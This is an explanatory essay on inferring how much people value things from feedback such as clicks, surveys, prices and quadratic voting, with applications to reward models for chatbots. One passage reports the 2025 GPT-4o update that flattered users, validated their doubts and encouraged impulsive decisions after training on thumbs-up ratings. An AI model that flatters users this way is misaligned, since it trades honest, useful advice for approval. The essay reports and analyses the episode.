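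Like the "not interested" button in Shirali's model, this click has little purpose other than giving the system information. The researchers decided against using likes as the anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

If only people who don't value a notification click "See less often", then for any other action,

share not valued = rate of "See less often" after the action / rate among people who took the action but didn't value the notification

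Suppose people click "See less often" on 0.7% of all the notifications they have clicked on, and on 2% of the clicked notifications they don't value. Then 0.7 / 2 = 35% of clicked notifications were not valued, and 65% were.

The second rate is hard to observe. Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed had no value to anyone, with notifications chosen by an algorithm, which they assumed were valuable half the time.

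The researchers also had to account for people often looking at a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it. For example, the rate of "See less often" might be 2% for unwanted notifications that people have clicked on, but only 1% for unwanted notifications in general. A model that used the 1% rate would estimate that 70% of clicked notifications were not valued, making a click look like a sign that the notification was unwanted. The real model had the same problem. It estimated a 32% chance that a clicked notification was valued before the researchers included the effect of clicking on "See less often", and a 65% chance afterwards.

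| Action | Chance that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |
| Liked, retweeted, quoted, or stayed for more than 20 seconds | 95–100% |

Retweeting, liking, and staying on a tweet for more than 12 seconds were each slightly stronger evidence of value than replying, even though writing a reply takes more effort. A reply was stronger evidence than a click. Twitter's 2023 formula, by contrast, gave a reply as much weight as 54 likes. The comparison is loose because the formula ranked the main feed and the study covered only notifications.

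The study also doesn't measure preference strength, because it treats value as yes or no. Its figures for replies and clicks show that a reply is stronger evidence than a click that the user valued the notification, not that the user valued it more.

Milli and colleagues describe five kinds of evidence that could support such a measure, and they tested one of them, whether the results fit together sensibly. They expected every action except turning notifications off to raise the chance that the user valued the notification above its 50% starting point, and some actions to raise it more than others. The final model met these expectations, but a simpler one, which treated all actions as unrelated once you know whether the user valued the notification, put the chance at zero for almost every action.

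This check is weaker than it looks because the researchers added the link from clicking to "See less often" after an earlier version gave implausible results. A model revised in this way will tend to pass a test of whether its results look reasonable. The researchers suggested stronger tests for later, such as comparing the estimates with users' survey answers or checking whether more people complain or leave when the platform ranks by the new measure.

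### Asking users directly

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since used surveys to learn what engagement shows about viewers' interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers of short videos to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matched their interests. Only 48% of the videos that the company's earlier rules had identified as matching a viewer's interests did so according to the viewer.

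Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers, using the main system's existing predictions of what each user would do, along with some new data about users and videos.

| | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The behavioural data were therefore useful once Meta had survey answers to calibrate them against. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's score to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.8%. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%. However, content that matches someone's interests isn't necessarily good for them. Reducing the five-point survey answers to yes or no also discarded most of what they might have shown about preference strength.

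*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), another study led by Milli, compared Twitter's ranked feed with the newest posts from the accounts people followed. The ranked feed contained more angry and hostile political posts, and users did not prefer its political posts. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown people more of their own side's views.

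### When feedback is nearly free

Unlike Facebook comments, ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings take one click, and people use them to tell OpenAI what they think of an answer. These ratings can still mislead a model trained on them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

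OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the clicks did alone. But it does show that deliberate feedback can still measure the wrong thing, because a user who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant may sincerely give that response a thumbs-up.

Charging for the thumbs-up wouldn't necessarily help, because a delighted user might pay more than one given useful criticism. The small group of users who tried the update before release also seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A developer could calibrate the clicks as Meta did, by asking a random sample of users some weeks later whether the advice had turned out well, then measuring how strongly a thumbs-up on each kind of answer predicts their responses.

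## Whose preferences gain weight when people pay to be heard?

When feedback costs money, richer people's preferences gain weight because a dollar matters less to them. When it takes time or effort, the preferences of people with more free time gain weight instead. Giving everyone the same budget removes both advantages, but it shows only what matters most to each person, not who cares more.

### What $10 costs at two incomes

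Economists often assume that utility grows with the logarithm of income, so a 1% rise is worth the same to everyone. Giving up $10 then lowers the utility of someone with an income of $20,000 a year by log(20,000) − log(19,990) = 0.0005. For someone with an income of $200,000, the loss is 0.00005, a tenth as much. If both would gain equally from a better answer, and the first would pay up to $10 for it, the second would pay up to $100.

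Income distorts the total when a developer adds up prices from different people. It doesn't distort comparisons within one person, because it raises or lowers all of that person's prices together.

Even so, adding up prices can be fairer than counting votes. A minority with strong preferences always loses a vote to a majority that barely cares, as in the earlier case where 60% preferred A by 1 unit and 40% preferred B by 5. Prices let the minority show how much the outcome matters to them, although wealth can cancel this out.

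Suppose 90 users of the college application chatbot come from families earning $200,000 a year and would each pay $2 to avoid reading about the Pell Grant, while 10 come from families earning $20,000 and would each pay $15 to read about it.

| Method | Leave the grant out | Mention the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Count votes | 90 | 10 |
| Add up prices | $180 | $150 |
| Divide each price by family income, then add | 0.0009 | 0.0075 |

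The two sides are much closer in dollars than in votes, but the grant still loses. It wins easily once the developer converts the dollars into utility.

The conversion depends on the assumption that utility is logarithmic in income. If the value of a dollar were instead inversely proportional to the square of income, the low-income students' dollars would count a hundred times as much as the others', rather than ten times. Choices between lotteries can help show how quickly money loses value for one person, but they can't show how that person's utility compares with anyone else's.

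### When economists reject willingness to pay

Standard market models treat the outcome with the highest total willingness to pay as the best one, which implicitly assumes that everyone values money equally. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) drops this assumption and gives each person two private values, one for the good and one for money. Willingness to pay is the first divided by the second, so a person may offer a high price because they strongly need the good or because they have plenty of money. *Obstacles to Redistribution Through Markets and One Solution* shows that data on what people buy at each price can't separate the two values well enough to choose the best policy. A planner also needs other information, such as a measure of quality that varies for unrelated reasons.

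Economists who defend willingness to pay can reply that the winners could compensate the losers. Say a user on $200,000 would pay $100 for a change, and a user on $20,000 would pay $20 to prevent it. Under the logarithmic formula, the poorer user loses twice as much utility as the richer one gains. But if the richer user paid the poorer one $60, both would be better off with the change. This defence is much weaker when prices are hypothetical and no money changes hands, or when the developer keeps the money.

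Prices are still a good guide in many cases. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, argued that markets work well for most affordable, everyday goods because differences in willingness to pay mainly reflect taste. They work less well for expensive essentials such as housing, where low willingness to pay often signals hardship. Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, gave a rough threshold for a simple case with prices spread evenly and revenue shared equally. A single price is best unless an extra dollar is worth more than twice the average to people at some level of willingness to pay.

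By the same reasoning, adding up what people will pay should be fairly safe for a chatbot's tone but is more likely to mislead for advice about debt or benefits.

A government could also leave prices alone and deal with inequality through taxes. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) sets out conditions that would justify this, including that people's tastes are unrelated to their ability to earn. The college example doesn't meet that condition, because the students who want to hear about the grant are the ones from poor families.

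### Rescaling each person's prices

A developer could ask users for their incomes and divide by them, as in the table. But once users know that a low income makes their feedback count more, they have a reason to understate their income. Akbarpour and colleagues described the same problem for public housing: if officials offer better terms to people who expect to be poor, everyone gains by claiming to expect that.

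Whitfill and Slocum instead proposed dividing each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If one labeler states prices of $20, $40 and $60, and another states $2, $4 and $6, the standard deviations are $20 and $2, so both sets become 1, 2 and 3.

Dividing by the spread assumes that everyone cares equally overall. It is right if the first labeler is simply richer or likes large numbers. It is wrong if the first labeler cares ten times as much, or happened to get medical questions while the second got questions about style. Assigning thousands of prompts at random would even out the questions, but not how much each labeler cares.

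Whitfill and Slocum found that the rescaled prices formed a single peak, and took this as a sign that differences between labelers weren't a problem in aggregate. But this check can't show whether labelers care equally, because rescaling gives every labeler's prices the same spread whether or not they do.

### Speaking for a developer or for oneself

Whether rescaling loses anything important depends on whom the labelers speak for. Whitfill and Slocum said they were trying to learn one preference, the developer's, not to add up preferences across people. Paid annotators are then like thermometers in the same room, some marked in Fahrenheit and others in Celsius. The developer should convert their readings to a common scale, and an annotator's wealth should not affect the result.

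The developer still has to tell annotators whether to answer "What would you pay for this?", based on their own tastes and budget, or "How much should the company care about this?", which requires a judgment on someone else's behalf.

Users who speak for themselves, by contrast, may really differ in how much they have at stake. A patient who relies on a chatbot to understand a diagnosis may care more about nearly every answer than someone who uses it to write limericks. Rescaling gives them equal influence. A developer might choose that for fairness, on the principle of one person, one vote, but it doesn't measure who cares more.

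Gölz and colleagues described a reward model fitted to many people's choices as the utility function of a "mythical" user. If a developer fits the model to users' unscaled prices, this user's tastes will be closer to those of rich people.

### Paying in time instead

Asking people to spend time instead of money doesn't put them on an equal footing, because everyone has 24 hours in a day but some people have fewer of them free. If the logarithmic formula applies to free time, giving up a minute is about five times as great a sacrifice for someone with one free hour a day as for someone with five. People also differ in how much they can do in a minute, and the closing of US disability offices showed that extra difficulty can discourage the people who most need help.

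Time spent on feedback is also lost to everyone, while money paid goes to someone else. Suppose a developer can grant only half of users' requests for personal features, and the values of these features to the users who request them are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes of their time.

| How the developer chooses | Average gain per user |
|---|---|
| At random | 5 minutes |
| Users who spend 10 minutes asking | 2.5 minutes |
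| Users who pay the value of 10 minutes, with the money shared among all users | 7.5 minutes |

Asking for effort picks out the users who care most, but their effort uses up two-thirds of what they gain. Choosing users at random leaves twice as much net benefit. Charging money does best of the three here, provided that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

The result reverses when a few people care far more than the rest. Suppose a tenth of users value a feature at 100 minutes of their time, the others value it at 1 minute, and the developer can grant a tenth of requests. Choosing at random gives an average gain of 1.1 minutes per user. Requiring two minutes of effort raises the average to 9.8 minutes, because only the users who care a lot will make the effort.

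Feedback used for training can also help people other than the sender. A complaint that takes ten minutes to write and saves a thousand users a minute each is well worth the time, though only the writer spends those ten minutes.

### Equal budgets and quadratic voting

Another option is to give everyone the same number of credits to spend on the issues they care about. In quadratic voting, n votes on one issue cost n² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5. With 100 credits, a person can buy 10 votes on one issue, or 5 on each of four.

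The rising price is meant to make people spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. Someone who values one issue at 3 and another at 4 does best with 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which costs 36 + 64 = 100 credits. At that point, one more credit would be equally useful on either issue. If every vote cost the same, this person would do best to spend all 100 credits on the second issue, and the votes wouldn't show that the first mattered almost as much.

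The original version of quadratic voting used real money. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) explains that it aims to give people votes in proportion to their willingness to pay. This brings back the wealth problem. Giving everyone the same number of credits avoids that problem, but someone who values the two issues at 30 and 40 also buys 6 and 8 votes. In effect, the budget divides each person's values by their overall size, much as Whitfill and Slocum's method does, so it also can't show who cares more overall.

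The votes also depend on which other issues are on the list. If a third issue worth 12 is added, the best split becomes about 2.3, 3.1 and 9.2 votes. The first two issues each lose more than half of their votes, although the person cares about them as much as before.

As with the limited signals in job markets, how people split their votes depends on where they expect to make a difference. If the person in the example thinks a vote is twice as likely to matter on the first issue, the best split is about 8.3 votes on the first and 5.5 on the second, which reverses the order of the two issues.

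Quadratic voting can still produce better decisions than majority rule. In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2019) asked Californians about four ballot proposals and used the answers to simulate thousands of elections. They compared quadratic voting with storable votes, which also let people express how strongly they feel. In the simulations, both systems raised average welfare above majority voting, and quadratic voting raised it more. But quadratic voting also led more often to a minority winning when it shouldn't have.

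### Do credits measure strength better than ratings?

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) asked American voters about ten policies, such as a higher minimum wage. They randomly assigned people to use a seven-point rating scale (1,095 people), quadratic voting with 100 credits (1,048) or both (1,055).

| | Rating scale | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
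| Share of answers that people revised | 8% | 35% |
| People with strong views on at least eight policies | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| How people rated the survey, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The third row covers the people who did both, with three or more votes treated as a strong view. The method itself causes some of that drop, since strong views now use up credits. Quarfoot and colleagues also suspected that some people spent leftover credits on issues they had no opinion about.

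A better test is whether the votes predict what people do. The researchers asked people which issues they wanted more information about so that they could take action. People who gave a policy the highest rating asked for information about it 42% of the time. People who bought at least three votes for a policy asked at nearly the same average rate, but within that group, those who bought more votes were more likely to ask. People give up nothing by ticking a box for more information, though, so asking doesn't show that they would act.

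Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues tested how well quadratic votes and ratings matched people's donation choices. *In a nutshell* (2022), a summary from the team's own Crowd Dynamics Lab, reports that people gave their views on several social causes, then said how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would donate to each. Quadratic votes matched the donations better than ratings did, especially with medium or large budgets. In a preliminary follow-up, the team found no significant improvement over ratings when every vote cost the same, or when prices were quadratic but there was no budget.

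The largest of these experiments, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten's *Who cares?* (2024), compared three methods among 3,551 Americans: ratings, ratings plus a question about personal importance, and quadratic voting. Participants could then pledge part of a possible $100 prize to campaign groups, and four months later some could also write to their senators. The table shows how much more strongly each method's answers predicted these actions than ratings alone did. The figures compare the behaviour of people at the two ends of each scale, in standard deviations.

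| Behaviour | Quadratic voting | Ratings plus importance |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| Donation on immigration | +0.37 | +0.19 |
| Length of letter on abortion | +0.68 | +0.38 |
| Length of letter on the minimum wage | +0.03 | +0.08 |

Quadratic voting did clearly better than ratings in the first three rows. But comparing the ends of the scales favours quadratic voting, because buying seven votes is a more extreme answer than choosing "a great deal". Cavaillé and colleagues noted that the noise grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them hardly changed. They also lost 10% of the data with quadratic voting and 4% with the other methods.

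These tests compared different people, and those who bought more votes on gun control tended to donate more. So even when everyone has the same budget, votes give some information about who cares more about an issue. Still, Cavaillé and colleagues questioned whether two people who each buy three votes care equally.

Better measurement might not change decisions either. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias showed city councillors in Brisbane residents' preferences, expressed as either quadratic votes or ratings. The councillors followed those preferences about equally closely in both groups, though the pilot was too small to rule out a difference.

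Whitfill and Slocum suggested that future work on reward learning could collect prices from a fixed budget. An annotator can't sensibly divide 100 credits among 5,000 pairs of answers, so a developer would have to use batches of perhaps ten. The same pair would then get more votes in a batch of unimportant pairs than in a batch of important ones. It would help to put one reference pair in every batch and compare the other pairs' votes with it. If the reference gets 2 votes in one batch and 5 in another, a pair with 6 votes counts three times as much as the reference in the first batch but only 1.2 times as much in the second.

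### Who turns up, and how often

All these methods measure only the preferences of people who take part. Suppose a chatbot adopts a friendlier tone that 900 users like and 100 dislike. Each user who likes the change would give up one minute to keep it, and each user who dislikes it would give up five to reverse it. The total gain is 900 − 500 = 400 minutes. If feedback takes two minutes, only the 100 critics will send any, even if everyone expects it to work. The developer would see unanimous opposition to a change that helped users overall. Giving each message more weight because it took effort would make this worse.

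Organised groups can make their feedback look like it took more effort than it did. If a campaign gives its supporters a complaint to paste, each message may look like ten minutes' work but take ten seconds to send. A developer who treats the messages as independent will also count one person's argument hundreds of times.

Quadratic voting gives groups a further advantage. If one user cares only about privacy and another only about humour, each can buy 10 votes on their own issue for 100 credits. If they agree to help each other, each can buy 7 votes on each issue for a total of 98 credits, giving each issue 14 votes. With a flat price per vote, the same deal would gain them nothing.

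People can exploit the same weakness with duplicate accounts. When votes cost real money, a person with $100 can buy 10 votes through one account, or 100 votes by spending $1 through each of 100 accounts. When every account comes with free credits, a second account doubles the person's votes at no cost.

Equal budgets limit simple exaggeration because nobody can give every issue the maximum, but users who know the rules can still mislead the developer. Someone who cares equally about ten issues can cast three votes on each, or ten on just one. If everyone expects others to vote for fixing medical errors, each person may save credits for something else, and medical errors could get too few votes.

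A developer could reduce several of these problems by inviting a random sample of verified users and paying them for their time. Mildly satisfied users would then have a reason to answer, and campaigns couldn't flood the results with volunteers. Campaign members who were invited could still coordinate their votes, but they would make up only about the same share of the sample as of all verified users.
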